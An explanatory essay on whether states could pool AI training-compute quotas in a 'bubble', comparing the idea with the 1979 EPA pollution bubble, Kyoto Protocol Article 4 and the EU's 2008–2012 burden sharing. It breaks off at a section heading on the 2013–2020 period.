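# Joint Fulfilment Bubbles: Should Groups of States Be Allowed to Combine AI Compute Quotas?

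## Compute quotas, training ceilings and bubbles: the basic terms

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several international agreements, proposed by researchers since 2023, that would regulate or forbid training above a certain number of operations. Such an agreement could also give each state a quota. Suppose that one did, and that five neighbouring states were each allowed 2 × 10²⁴ operations a year for training AI models. The model they want takes 10²⁵, so none of them can train it alone. They ask the other parties to treat them as a single party with a quota of 10²⁵, which they would use in one jointly owned data centre. The other parties have to decide whether this gives small states fair access to something large states already have, or lets a coalition build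 a model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

In a bubble, or "joint fulfilment" in treaty language, an agreement holds several states to their combined total, and those states decide among themselves how much of it each one gets (burden sharing). The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let the European Union meet a greenhouse-gas target this way. No known treaty allows this for compute.

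### What the limits would count

Compute here means the computing work needed to train or run an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform in vast numbers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can notice the power these chips draw, suppliers can withhold them, and regulators can measure their output.

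A treaty could also count the chips themselves. Chips differ in speed, so the count needs a common unit. This is usually the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest using this unit to add up the hours that a company's different chips have run.

The two units measure different things. H100-equivalents describe capacity and FLOP describe work done, and converting one into the other takes some assumptions:

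FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 10,000 H100-equivalents deliver about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year. A quota of chips therefore limits how fast a state can train, but it doesn't limit the size of a run unless the treaty also limits the run's duration. A quota of FLOP limits size directly, but inspectors then have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. The quotas in the example above are small. About 160 H100s running all year would use one up, whereas *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

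A *national compute quota* is the amount of training compute, or of AI chips, that an agreement would allow one state in a set period. The *global total* is the sum of these quotas. A *training ceiling*, or frontier limit, is the most compute that any single training run may use, whoever carries it out. An agreement could have either quotas or a ceiling without the other, and the effect of merging depends heavily on which it has.

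How well a ceiling works depends on how it defines a single training run. States can merge their compute without putting the chips in one building. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any chips that work as one system, even if they are far apart, and Barnett lists training spread over many small sites among the developments that could defeat a ceiling. States could also take turns, with the first training a model up to its own quota and then passing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to the second for further training. To catch this, the ceiling has to cover all the compute that has gone into a model, wherever the work took place. Existing thresholds leave some of this unsettled. Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether to count only the main phase of training or also later improvements to the model and the compute used to run it.

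### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q₁, Q₂, … Qₙ | the quotas of the *n* states that want to merge |
| S | their summed quotas, Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ |
| G | the global total, which includes the quotas of states outside the bubble |
| C | the training ceiling |
| R | the largest run that the merged states could carry out |

The largest possible run is the smaller of the summed quotas and the ceiling:

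R = min(S, C)

If the agreement has no separate ceiling, only the states' combined allowance limits them, and R = S.

Before the merger, the largest run each member could carry out was the smaller of its own quota and C. Merging does not change S or G, but it can greatly increase the largest possible run. In the example, that run grows from 2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP if there is no ceiling. A ceiling of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent any increase, and the five states would gain only a shared building.

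Quotas without a ceiling therefore also limit the size of training runs, because no one state has very much compute, though the drafters may not have intended this. A bubble raises that limit while complying with every quota in the treaty. The effect on the rest of the world depends on the quotas outside the bubble. If a large state already holds a quota above S, the merged states are catching up with it, and the largest run in the world stays the same size. If no state does, the bubble allows a larger run than any state could carry out alone.

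### Harm from a total and harm from a concentration

None of this would matter for carbon dioxide, which stays in the air long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Portugal warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Finland. If Portugal emits more and Finland correspondingly less, the climate is no worse off, and the other parties to a climate treaty have little reason to care how a group divides its total, provided the total was honest.

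A training ceiling addresses a different harm, the danger from a single highly capable model. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can be more dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that most proposals for this reason use training compute as a first filter for models that might be dangerous. Five models trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each use as much compute in total as one trained with 10²⁵, but on this view the single large model is the one to worry about. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives another reason to set the limit at training. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can afterwards run on a few, and its weights are easy to copy. No state could readily prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, so dividing the compute differently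 after the large run doesn't help.

Compute is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The five states need a 5-fold reduction before each can train the model within its own quota, which would take about 18 months at the slowest estimated rate and about 5 months at the fastest. If the quotas and ceiling stay fixed, refusing the merger therefore only delays that model. To keep holding capability down, both the ceiling and the quotas have to fall every year.

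Totals matter for AI too. Larsen and Dean, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, count both model training and the experiments that improve algorithms and data as compute that advances AI. Many modest experiments can add up to fast progress without a single large run. A limit on total compute therefore affects the pace of research, while a limit on the size of a single run affects the power of the next model. Merging quotas leaves the limit on the total intact, at least if the states would have used their whole quotas anyway, but puts pressure on the limit on single runs.

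### The American air-pollution bubble of 1979

American regulators faced the same problem with factory smoke and also used the term "bubble". Their rules had limited each process in a plant separately. In December 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency offered an alternative, which its administrator, Douglas Costle, described in EPA (1979) as drawing an imaginary bubble around the whole plant. If removing a pound of particulates (fine solid pollution) cost a dollar at one machine and 50 cents at another, the manager could remove less at the first and more at the second, as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise. The chemical company DuPont estimated that it might cut its yearly spending on air pollution from $136 million to $55 million, though the agency had not checked this estimate.

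Total emissions from the smokestacks were never the only test, though. EPA told states in its full policy, *Recommendation for Alternative Emission Reduction Options Within State Implementation Plans* (1979), to reject any trade that might breach air-quality standards "even though total emissions do not increase". Its example was a plant that controlled the dust from trucks on its roads more strictly and the particulates from its stack less strictly. This could leave total emissions unchanged but make the air more harmful for people living nearby. EPA required air-quality modelling for trades between several plants, except for trades in hydrocarbons. It also barred plants from trading coke-oven particulates, which cause cancer, against any other particulates. The local concentrations that such rules guard against are commonly called "hot spots".

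An interim version of the policy, published in the Federal Register (1982), sorted pollutants by how they spread. Nitrogen oxides and the vapours that help form smog act over broad regions, so the agency generally accepted "pound for pound" trades in them. Sulphur dioxide, particulates and carbon monoxide do their damage near the source, so a plant that wanted to trade them had to show that the trade would not worsen the air people breathed.

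The final policy, in the Federal Register (1986), made the local tests stricter and more graduated. Trades in the second group of pollutants could go ahead without modelling if total emissions did not rise, the two sources were within about 250 metres of each other, the increase came from the taller stack and the surroundings met further conditions. Other trades needed a limited model of the sources involved. The agency now required this model to check every affected point over a full year of weather, instead of only the spot with the highest predicted pollution, as before. Trades that failed this check generally needed a full-scale model. Very small trades were exempt, but the agency lowered the cut-off from 100 tons a year to 40 for sulphur dioxide and 25 for particulates.

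The agency was also wary of reductions that existed only on paper. A plant that burned clean fuel might emit far less than its permit allowed, and by transferring the difference to another smokestack it could raise actual pollution without exceeding the combined permits. The 1979 policy barred such transfers unless the plant showed that the state's clean-air plan did not depend on the lower figure. By 1986 the agency generally used the lower of actual and permitted emissions as its baseline. Compute quotas would raise the same problem wherever a state held an *unused allowance*, the part of its quota that it would not have used. Pooling would let other states use that part, which could increase the total compute actually used for training.

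Training compute is more like sulphur dioxide than carbon dioxide, because concentrating it can be harmful even when the total stays the same. A training ceiling serves roughly the same purpose as the agency's local tests, but it is much cruder. Engineers can estimate where a plume will come down, but nobody has a comparable model for estimating danger from FLOP. While a badly placed smokestack harms its neighbours, a dangerous model trained in a pooled facility could harm people anywhere, including in states that had no say in the merger. Outsiders therefore have a stronger claim to be consulted than they would over a carbon bubble.

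Concentrating compute makes inspection easier, an advantage that concentrating smoke lacks. The regime Barnett describes would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and one shared site is simpler to watch than five scattered ones. Inspectors would still have to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. One possible mechanism that Sastry and colleagues list is a physical limit on the connections between chips, which would cap how many can work together. A pooled facility with such a limit could serve five national projects side by side but could not combine them into one large run.

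### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no known agreement between governments sets national compute quotas. Governments have written compute thresholds into law, but crossing one brings duties rather than a ban. Scholefield and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training above 10²⁶. Researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP upwards, but these mostly set limits per model rather than per state. Some recent proposals address companies instead. On 18 November 2026, Larsen and Dean called on AI companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, and to use at most 15 percent of it to make AI more capable. They estimate that such a cap,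 starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Their cap applies to each company's own compute, so it gives states no quotas to combine. A bubble of compute quotas is so far only an idea, based on an analogy with pollution.

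## Kyoto's Article 4: how the rule was negotiated and what it says

The Kyoto Protocol limited each industrialised country's greenhouse-gas emissions for the five years from 2008 to 2012, called the *commitment period*. Each country's limit, called its *assigned amount*, was in most cases a percentage of its 1990 emissions, multiplied by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a figure of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the period. Annex B of the treaty lists the percentages. Article 4 let countries meet their limits as a group, and most of its wording comes from an argument about the European Union.

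### An earlier version in the ozone treaty

The European Community, the branch of the EU that could sign treaties, already had such a rule. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited each country's production and consumption of certain ozone-destroying chemicals, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Its Article 2(8) allowed the member states of a *regional economic integration organization* to meet the consumption limits jointly. The term covers any body to which states have transferred some of their powers, but in practice it meant the Community. The members' combined consumption had to stay within their combined limits. They had to send the terms of their agreement to the treaty's secretariat before the date of the reduction it covered, and the agreement took effect only if the organization and all its members had joined the treaty.

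The rule suited a common market, where goods cross internal borders freely and national consumption is hard to measure. It did not cover the limits on production. A treaty can therefore let a group pool one limit while each member must still meet a second limit individually. Similarly, a compute agreement could let states merge their quotas and still keep a training ceiling.

### The EU's target and the objections to it

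The Kyoto Protocol's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, let industrialised countries pursue its loose aim of returning to 1990 emissions "individually or jointly". At first, the EU proposed keeping these words in the protocol, with no special rules for groups. In March 1997, at the sixth session of the talks, it proposed a cut of 15 percent and showed how its 15 members had divided it. Austria, Denmark and Germany, for instance, would each cut their emissions by 25 percent, while Portugal could increase its own by 40 percent.

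The EU was asking all other industrialised countries to accept a uniform cut. *The European Union and quantified emission limitation and reduction commitments* (Schiele, 2010) recounts that the EU had failed to agree on one internally because Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain feared for their economic development. An article reprinted in *Climate Change and the Law* (Wold, Hunter and Powers, 2013) describes dividing the cut among the members as fundamental to winning their support for any target.

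Australia, which wanted a different target for each country, quickly made use of the EU ministers' conclusions. Its submission of 27 March, printed in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997), proposed that every industrialised country's target lie between a 30 percent cut and a 40 percent increase, a range taken from those conclusions.

The same submission set out strict rules for organizations such as the Community. Before joining the protocol, an organization would have to declare its powers in detail, and the other parties would have to accept the declaration. An organization that certified that it could ensure full compliance could take sole responsibility for a single target. Otherwise each member state would be responsible for its own target. States that joined the organization after the protocol's adoption would count as members only if the parties agreed to recognise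 them at their next review of targets. Australia wanted to know whom to hold responsible. The Community and its members shared powers over climate policy, so neither could carry out the whole treaty alone, and outsiders could not tell which of them held which powers.

Governments first formally debated the matter at the seventh session, in Bonn that summer, where Australia and Japan pressed the point about unclear powers. The EU replied that it was still working out its position. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, asked for a text sooner in a letter to Johny Lahure, a minister from Luxembourg, which then held the EU presidency. Lahure answered that only the EU's environment ministers could decide, and that they would not meet until October.

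Meanwhile, Estrada wrote a milder form of the Australian idea into that autumn's draft (UNFCCC 1997). The organization and its members would report how they had divided their responsibilities. The other parties would review the division, but could only ask for more information or make recommendations.

The EU's own text, dated 25 October, appeared in a later instalment of the UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997). Its wording closely followed Montreal's. A group would comply if its members' combined reductions reached the combined level the protocol required of them. The group could report its terms when it ratified the protocol or later, up to five years before the end of the period, and could change them afterwards through a notice from all its members.

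Australia, Japan and the United States objected that this text had no rule on enlargement. The EU was preparing to admit several formerly communist countries whose emissions had fallen when their heavy industry collapsed. If they joined the bubble partway through the period, they would bring their spare allowances with them. The three governments also objected that the group could redistribute its targets during the period simply by giving notice. Members that expected a failure could have used this to shift the blame to whichever of them had least to lose. The draft that governments took to Kyoto, UNFCCC's *Adoption of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1997), therefore put the whole EU text in square brackets, the usual sign of unsettled wording, and pointed to the Australian alternative in a footnote.

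### The bargain at Kyoto

The conference opened on 1 December. On the 4th Japan made another proposal, and Estrada asked Harald Dovland of Norway to hold consultations on what delegates now called the "EU bubble". Within three days governments had accepted the principle and agreed on the combined test and on who would be responsible after a failure.

The negotiators still disagreed about how much control outsiders should have. UNFCCC's *Non-paper by the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1997), dated 7 December, presents two versions of the rule, one from the EU and one from a loose alliance of industrialised countries that included Japan, the United States, Canada and Australia. Estrada's compromise appeared in a new draft on 9 December (UNFCCC, 1997).

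| Issue | EU version | Alliance's version | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the other parties | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| When the group reports its terms | At ratification, or later up to a deadline | At ratification | At ratification |
| Changes to the terms | Possible at any time by notice | None during the period | None during the period |
| Limit on how far members can shift the burden | None | A percentage, left blank | None |
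| Changes in an organization's membership | No rule | No effect on existing targets | No effect on existing targets |

The alliance got its fixed terms, and the EU no longer had to seek other governments' consent. Negotiators also dropped the limit on shifting the burden, which would have capped each member's obligation at some percentage of the reduction that Annex B listed for it. Because the group's total was fixed, limiting how much reduction each member could take on would also have limited how much the others could shed.

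The last changes were small. Estrada's draft left the position of new members to future negotiations over targets, while the final wording settles it automatically. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, delegates went through the protocol article by article from 1:00 to 10:15 a.m. on 11 December. When they reached Article 4, Ambassador Slade of Samoa, who chaired the Alliance of Small Island States, said its members were accepting the article in the belief that only the EU would use it.

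The belief that only one group would use Article 4 had no legal force. The article is open to any industrialised country with a target, and other governments were interested in forming their own bubbles. The small island states could have insisted on Montreal's wording, which restricted joint fulfilment to members of a regional organization. Without that restriction, they had no way to stop a second group from using the article.

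### The six paragraphs

Article 4 takes up less than a page of the *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (Centre for International Law, 1997).

**Paragraph 1** contains the combined test. If the members' emissions over the period are E₁ to Eₙ and their assigned amounts are A₁ to Aₙ, they all comply as long as

E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ ≤ A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

If the group meets its combined total, even a member that emitted far more than its share faces no consequence under Kyoto. The EU's own law was stricter. According to an EU progress report carried by EU Monitor, an EU decision still obliged each member to act, even though missing its target had no consequence under Kyoto while the EU met its total. Paragraph 1 also requires the group's agreement to state an emission level for each member. It doesn't restrict how the group sets these levels or expressly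 require them to add up to the combined total. In a 2006 report quoted by Schiele, the Community admitted that its members' percentages "no longer exactly match" the overall 92 percent.

Paragraph 2 requires the members to notify the secretariat of their terms on the day they deposit their ratifications. The secretariat then informs everyone else, but the other parties have no vote on the terms. When the European Community signed the protocol on 29 April 1998, it declared that it and its members would act jointly, as the Official Journal of the European Communities (2002) records. The other governments received the terms four years later, in UNFCCC's *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States under Article 4* (2002).

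Paragraph 3 keeps the agreement in force for the whole commitment period. Members can't renegotiate their emission levels when one of them struggles to meet its own, and a member with spare allowances can't leave to sell them.

**Paragraph 4** covers changes in a regional organization's membership. Any change after the protocol's adoption does not affect existing commitments and applies only to targets that the parties adopt later. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 therefore stayed outside its bubble until the next commitment period.

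**Paragraphs 5 and 6** determine who is responsible if the group exceeds its total. Paragraph 5 covers any group of states, while paragraph 6 covers a group that acts within a regional organization which has itself joined the protocol.

Suppose states A and B each emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990, and Annex B limits both to 92 percent of their 1990 emissions. Each may then emit 460 million tonnes over five years, or 920 million together. They form a bubble in which A accepts a limit of 420 million tonnes and B receives one of 500 million. The table shows three possible outcomes, in millions of tonnes.

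| A emits (level 420) | B emits (level 500) | Total (limit 920) | Result under paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 515 | 915 | Both comply |
| 415 | 525 | 940 | A complies, B is 25 over |
| 450 | 500 | 950 | A is 30 over, B complies |

In the first case, B exceeds its level without consequence because A makes up for it. In the second, the group misses its total, so each state answers for its own level and only B has failed. In the third, if both states had stayed out of the bubble, A's emissions would have been legal, since its original limit was 460, and B's would have been illegal. The levels in the agreement replace the figures in Annex B even when the group fails, so A can end up in breach because it accepted a lower level to give B a higher one.

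If A and B belong to a regional organization that is also a party, paragraph 6 makes both B and the organization responsible for B's 25 million excess tonnes in the second case. A is still not responsible. Schiele and several of the commentators Schiele cites read this as joint and several liability, under which the other parties could pursue B, the organization or both. Without the organization, paragraph 5 would apply, and they could pursue only B. The five neighbours in the earlier compute example, who have a contract and a shared building but no common institution, would be in the position paragraph 5 describes.

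Under rules the parties adopted later, a party that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 times the excess from its next period's allowance and could not sell allowances in the meantime. B would lose 32.5 million tonnes. This penalty makes sense for carbon dioxide, because lower emissions later make up for higher emissions now. It would work much less well for compute, because cutting a state's quota next year does nothing about a model it has already trained. A compute agreement would therefore have to stop an excessive training run before it finished.

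Kyoto kept Montreal's combined test, which a group passes or fails as a whole, and the duty to report the group's terms. Neither treaty lets the other parties reject a group's arrangement. The biggest change was to open joint fulfilment to groups with no common institutions. Kyoto also required groups to report earlier, at ratification, and dropped the condition that every member of an organization must have joined the treaty. It added rules on duration, enlargement and liability, which have no counterpart in Montreal's Article 2(8).

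### Did the Community owe a cut of its own?

Annex B lists each of the Community's 15 members, and the Community itself, at 92 percent. The protocol doesn't explain how the Community's entry relates to those of its members. Most people assumed that it restated the members' shared obligation. Schiele, a legal scholar at the University of Augsburg, argues that it was a separate obligation, and that the Community owed a further 8 percent reduction on top of the 8 percent its members owed between them.

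This argument rests mainly on the text. Annex B names the Community as a party with its own figure, without qualification and with no footnote marking it as only a sum. The Community also notified the secretariat that it was joining the Article 4 agreement alongside its members, which Schiele thinks would have been unnecessary if its entry were merely declaratory. In addition, the committee that enforced the protocol read texts literally. In one early case it found an apparent gap in the rules that would have treated some parties unequally, but declined to fill it because its written mandate did not cover the matter. Schiele expected it to read Annex B just as literally.

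The history of the talks supports the opposite reading, as Schiele acknowledges. The EU's draft of October 1997 has no separate target for the Community. The members' emission levels in the 2002 agreement add up to a joint cut of 8 percent, which leaves no further cut for the Community to make. The UN experts who reviewed the Community's first report accepted that its target was the sum of its members' targets, and by 2010 no government had publicly disputed this.

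The arithmetic also favours the single-target reading. The Community has no emissions apart from those of its member states, so if the members' combined emissions are 92 percent of the 1990 level, the Community's are too. The extra entry requires a further cut only if the Community's reductions must come on top of its members', and Annex B doesn't say that they must. The drafters could have avoided the question with one sentence, but the single-target reading seems right to me on both the text and the history.

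At Kyoto, the EU asked for a footnote to Annex B saying that it would meet its commitments under Article 4, but governments agreed to put the statement in the conference report instead. Schiele recommended that the European Community seek an amendment, either to remove its entry in Annex B or to add an explanatory footnote. When the parties adopted targets for a second period in 2012, they added a footnote recording the understanding that the EU and its members would meet theirs jointly.

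The same ambiguity would be more dangerous in a compute agreement, because it could enlarge a group's allowance. Suppose a treaty listed five states with quotas of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and their regional organization with a quota of 10²⁵ FLOP. The group could claim that the organization's quota was additional, entitling it to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A treaty that lists both would need to state that the organization's quota is only the sum of its members' quotas.

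### What each safeguard guarded against

The group had to publish each member's level, so members could not simply blame one another if the group missed its total. Paragraph 5 uses these published levels to divide responsibility. Paragraph 6 addresses a problem specific to the Community, in which the organization and its members could each claim that the other had the power to act.

Because of the deadline at ratification, a country heading for a shortfall could not wait until near the end of the period and then declare a bubble with a country that had a surplus. The fixed term similarly stopped members of an existing group from shifting a failure to meet the target onto one member. The rule on enlargement stopped a group from raising its total by admitting new members with spare allowances.

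The alliance's two failed proposals had a different purpose. One would have required the other parties' approval, so that they could block an arrangement they considered harmful even if its accounts were in order. The other would have limited how much of the burden could be shifted, to keep any one member from straying too far from its listed target. The EU could resist both without much damage to the treaty, because only total emissions matter for carbon dioxide.

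The surviving safeguards all protect the total or make clear who is responsible for exceeding it. The five neighbours in the compute example could publish their shares when they ratified, keep the same terms and members throughout, accept liability for any excess, and still train their large model. To prevent that, a compute agreement would need either a separate training ceiling or the power of approval that the EU negotiated away at Kyoto.

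## How the European Union used its bubble, 1997 to 2020

Article 4 let the members of a bubble divide their total as they liked, but agreeing on a division was the hard part for the EU. In 1996 its 15 members still disagreed about how large a joint cut to propose and whether every country should make the same one. The cuts they had offered individually added up to only 3 percent. By March 1997 they had agreed to propose a 15 percent cut, with a separate target for each country. *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change* (Phylipsen and Blok, 2013) describes how they reached this agreement. Phylipsen and Blok, Utrecht University researchers whom the Dutch government had hired to support the negotiations, designed the method behind the deal.

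### The triptych method

Governments that wanted lenient targets gave three main reasons: they had a lot of heavy industry, they depended on coal, or they were poorer than the others and needed to grow. Phylipsen and Blok built on ideas from Bert Metz, the head of the Dutch delegation, and split each country's emissions into three parts, one for each reason. They called the method the triptych, after paintings in three panels.

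- **Power stations.** The calculation began with the expected growth in electricity production and lowered it to allow for more efficient use. It then set minimum shares for renewables and for plants that supply both heat and power, and maximum shares for coal and oil. Nuclear power followed each country's own plans.
- **Heavy industry**, such as steel, chemicals, paper and refining. Every country had to improve its energy efficiency by the same percentage each year. Countries whose factories were already efficient got no credit, because the data were too poor to compare them.
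- **Everything else**, including homes, transport, offices, light industry and farms. The method assumed that emissions per person would converge on a common level by 2030. Each country's allowance for 2010 lay on the path from its 1990 level to that common level.

Suppose the common level for 2030 is 4 tonnes per person. 2010 is halfway between 1990 and 2030, so on a straight path a poor country that emitted 2 tonnes per person in 1990 gets 3 in 2010, and a rich one that emitted 6 gets 5. If each has a projected population of ten million, their allowances for this part are 30 and 50 million tonnes.

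The three parts added up to a national figure, and each government could decide where to make its cuts. The same rules applied to every country, but the results differed because countries had different starting conditions.

The method was only a starting point for bargaining. At a workshop in Dublin in September 1996, facilitators had the negotiators put anonymous stickers on charts to show what cut they favoured and whether targets should differ. The negotiators agreed much more than they had thought, and settled on a joint cut of around 15 percent. At a second workshop, in Zeist in January 1997, Phylipsen and Blok presented their results and recalculated them on the spot when someone objected, for example, that their country burned a lot of peat or was sparsely populated. The negotiators also wrote down, again anonymously, what they considered a reasonable contribution from each of the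 others. They then asked the Dutch, who held the EU presidency, for a proposal. The Dutch discussed it with each government in turn and eventually loosened the poorer members' targets slightly at the expense of the richer ones.

Phylipsen and Blok credit the method with the agreement, but they are judging their own work. Still, most governments that had offered less than their triptych figure went about 10 percentage points further in the final deal, and Ireland went about 20 further. Greece, France and Portugal barely changed their offers. Analysts later applied versions of the method in Canada, China and elsewhere without working alongside the negotiators, and no government adopted the results. Economic models were also available in 1997, but negotiators distrusted them because they could not see how the models worked.

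### From 15 percent to 8

The environment ministers adopted the plan on 3 March 1997. They stressed that it was a negotiating position, not a commitment by the EU to act alone, as CORDIS's *Environment Council* records. The national targets added up to only about 10 of the planned 15 percent, and the ministers left the other 5 for later. Kyoto then set the EU's target at 8 percent, so they never had to divide the rest.

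They did have to reopen the division. Kyoto covered six gases, while the EU's plan had covered three, and it counted some of the carbon that forests absorb. Some governments also wanted easier targets. Coss (1998) reported in April that even the Netherlands, which had brokered the first deal, seemed to be backing away from its own commitment. Phylipsen and Blok ran the triptych again with the new rules, but the United Kingdom, which now held the presidency, did not use the results. Governments instead looked at which countries had given up least in the first round.

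Ministers reached a deal in June 1998 after what European Voice (1998) called marathon talks. Seven countries got smaller cuts, and only the United Kingdom agreed to a deeper one. The five countries allowed to increase their emissions all had to accept smaller increases. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 25 April 2002* (2002) made the new figures law and cited expected growth, energy mix and industrial structure as reasons for the differences between countries.

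The table shows both divisions as changes from the base year, which was 1990 for most gases. The base-year emissions come from the European Commission's *Assigned Amount Report of the European Union* (2006), and the last column multiplies them by the final targets.

| Member | March 1997 (%) | Final target (%) | Base-year emissions (million tonnes) | Permitted change per year (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
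| Luxembourg | −30 | −28 | 12.7 | −3.6 |
| Denmark | −25 | −21 | 69.3 | −14.6 |
| Germany | −25 | −21 | 1,232.5 | −258.8 |
| Austria | −25 | −13 | 79.0 | −10.3 |
| United Kingdom | −10 | −12.5 | 779.9 | −97.5 |
| Belgium | −10 | −7.5 | 146.9 | −11.0 |
| Italy | −7 | −6.5 | 519.5 | −33.8 |
| Netherlands | −10 | −6 | 214.6 | −12.9 |
| Finland | 0 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 563.9 | 0 |
| Sweden | +5 | +4 | 72.3 | +2.9 |
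| Ireland | +15 | +13 | 55.8 | +7.3 |
| Spain | +17 | +15 | 289.4 | +43.4 |
| Greece | +30 | +25 | 111.1 | +27.8 |
| Portugal | +40 | +27 | 60.9 | +16.5 |
| **Total** | | **−8.05** | **4,278.8** | **−344.6** |

(European Voice prints Austria's earlier cut as 21 percent, but the EU's proposal of March 1997 had 25.)

The simple average of the 15 final targets is a cut of only 2 percent. The group's total cut reaches 8 percent because the largest emitters accepted large cuts. Germany's cut alone equals three quarters of the group's net reduction. Luxembourg's cut is the deepest in percentage terms but hardly affects the total. The British cut almost exactly equals the five permitted increases combined.

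The members' combined amounts never exactly matched the Community's 8 percent target. After UN experts had reviewed the base-year figures, the members' amounts for the five years came to 19.4 million tonnes, or 0.1 percent, less than the Community's 19.6 billion, according to the amended version of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 December 2006* (2006). The Community kept the difference as spare allowances. In the decision's original version, the difference was about 11.4 million tonnes, and the European Commission (2006) ordered the transfer of 5 million of them to Denmark.

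### The results for 2008 to 2012

The group met its target easily. Its emissions averaged 11.7 percent below the base year, according to the European Commission. Over the five years it emitted 18.8 billion tonnes against a limit of 19.6 billion, before counting forests or any credits its members bought abroad.

Four members, Austria, Denmark, Luxembourg and Spain, emitted more than their targets allowed, even after counting the carbon their forests absorbed. Spain exceeded its target even though it was allowed to emit 15 percent more than in 1990. Morel and Shishlov (2014) calculated in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* that Italy would also have exceeded its target if its forests had not been counted.

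These governments closed the gap by buying units, each of which allowed them to emit one more tonne. They could buy them from countries with spare allowances or from projects that reduced emissions abroad. The European Environment Agency's *Progress towards 2008–2012 Kyoto targets in Europe* (2014) reports that nine of the 15 governments planned to buy a total of 328 million units, though it estimates that 280 million would have been enough. For Austria, Luxembourg and Spain, the purchases came to roughly 10 percent or more of base-year emissions.

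Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands also needed units because of the EU's emissions trading system, which started in 2005 and requires power stations and factories to hold an allowance for every tonne they emit. Each government gave part of its Kyoto amount to the companies that ran them and kept the rest to cover homes, cars, farms and other sources. Companies that emitted less than expected kept their spare allowances, so a government could be short of units even when its country's emissions were within target.

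By mid-2014 Italy still lacked about 18 million units. The European Environment Agency warned that the whole group's formal compliance depended on every member meeting its own target. Morel and Shishlov argued instead that every member would be compliant under Kyoto because the group had enough units in total. Article 4's combined test supports their view, although EU law was stricter. But they also noted that the EU had no agreed rule on which members would supply the missing units. Without such a rule, members of a bubble can dispute who must give up units even when the group has a comfortable surplus.

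Italy's government had by then approved the purchase it needed. Using the final data, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that nine of the 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto had emitted more than their targets, and that all nine complied by buying units.

### Policy, recession and German reunification

The group succeeded partly through luck. By 2006 it had cut its emissions by only 2.7 percent, according to European Environment Agency data cited in Greens/EFA's *EU emissions* (2008). IISD (2008) reported that the agency still expected the group to reach 8 percent, although Denmark, Italy and Spain were off track. The financial crisis followed, and the group's emissions fell by 9.7 percent between 2008 and 2012.

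The agency attributes 30 to 50 percent of the reduction across the EU to the recession, and more to other changes, mainly lower energy use per euro of output and a growing share of renewables. Poplawski-Stephens (2014), in *What would be the consequences of not meeting Kyoto carbon targets?*, considers the recession the main cause of the reductions within the trading system, because factories were producing less.

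The recession probably explains much of the surplus, but a rough calculation suggests that the group would have met its target even without the recession. Suppose that its emissions fell steadily from 2008 to 2012 and that the recession caused half of the fall. Without the recession, average emissions would have been about 9.5 percent below the base year. If the entire fall came in 2009, they would have been about 8 percent below, which is still just enough. Forests and purchased units would have added almost 3 percentage points.

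Climate policy did not cause all of the remaining reduction. Morel and Shishlov found that western countries had switched from oil to gas and that almost all of their economic growth had come from services. Some production had also moved abroad. Carbon dioxide emissions from goods and services consumed in the western Kyoto countries, including imports, rose 5.9 percent from 1990 to 2011.

The effect of German reunification is harder to isolate. East German industry collapsed just after 1990, so Germany's base year included emissions that soon disappeared, whatever the government did. Morel and Shishlov treat the fall in emissions before 1997 in the formerly communist countries as "hot air", a surplus that did not result from climate policy. They do not apply this to East Germany, because their figures count Germany as a single western country. But East Germany's collapse probably gave the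 EU's bubble some hot air too. Germany accounted for three quarters of the net cut, so the increases permitted in Spain, Greece and Portugal may have depended partly on that hot air.

### A new division for 2013 to 2020

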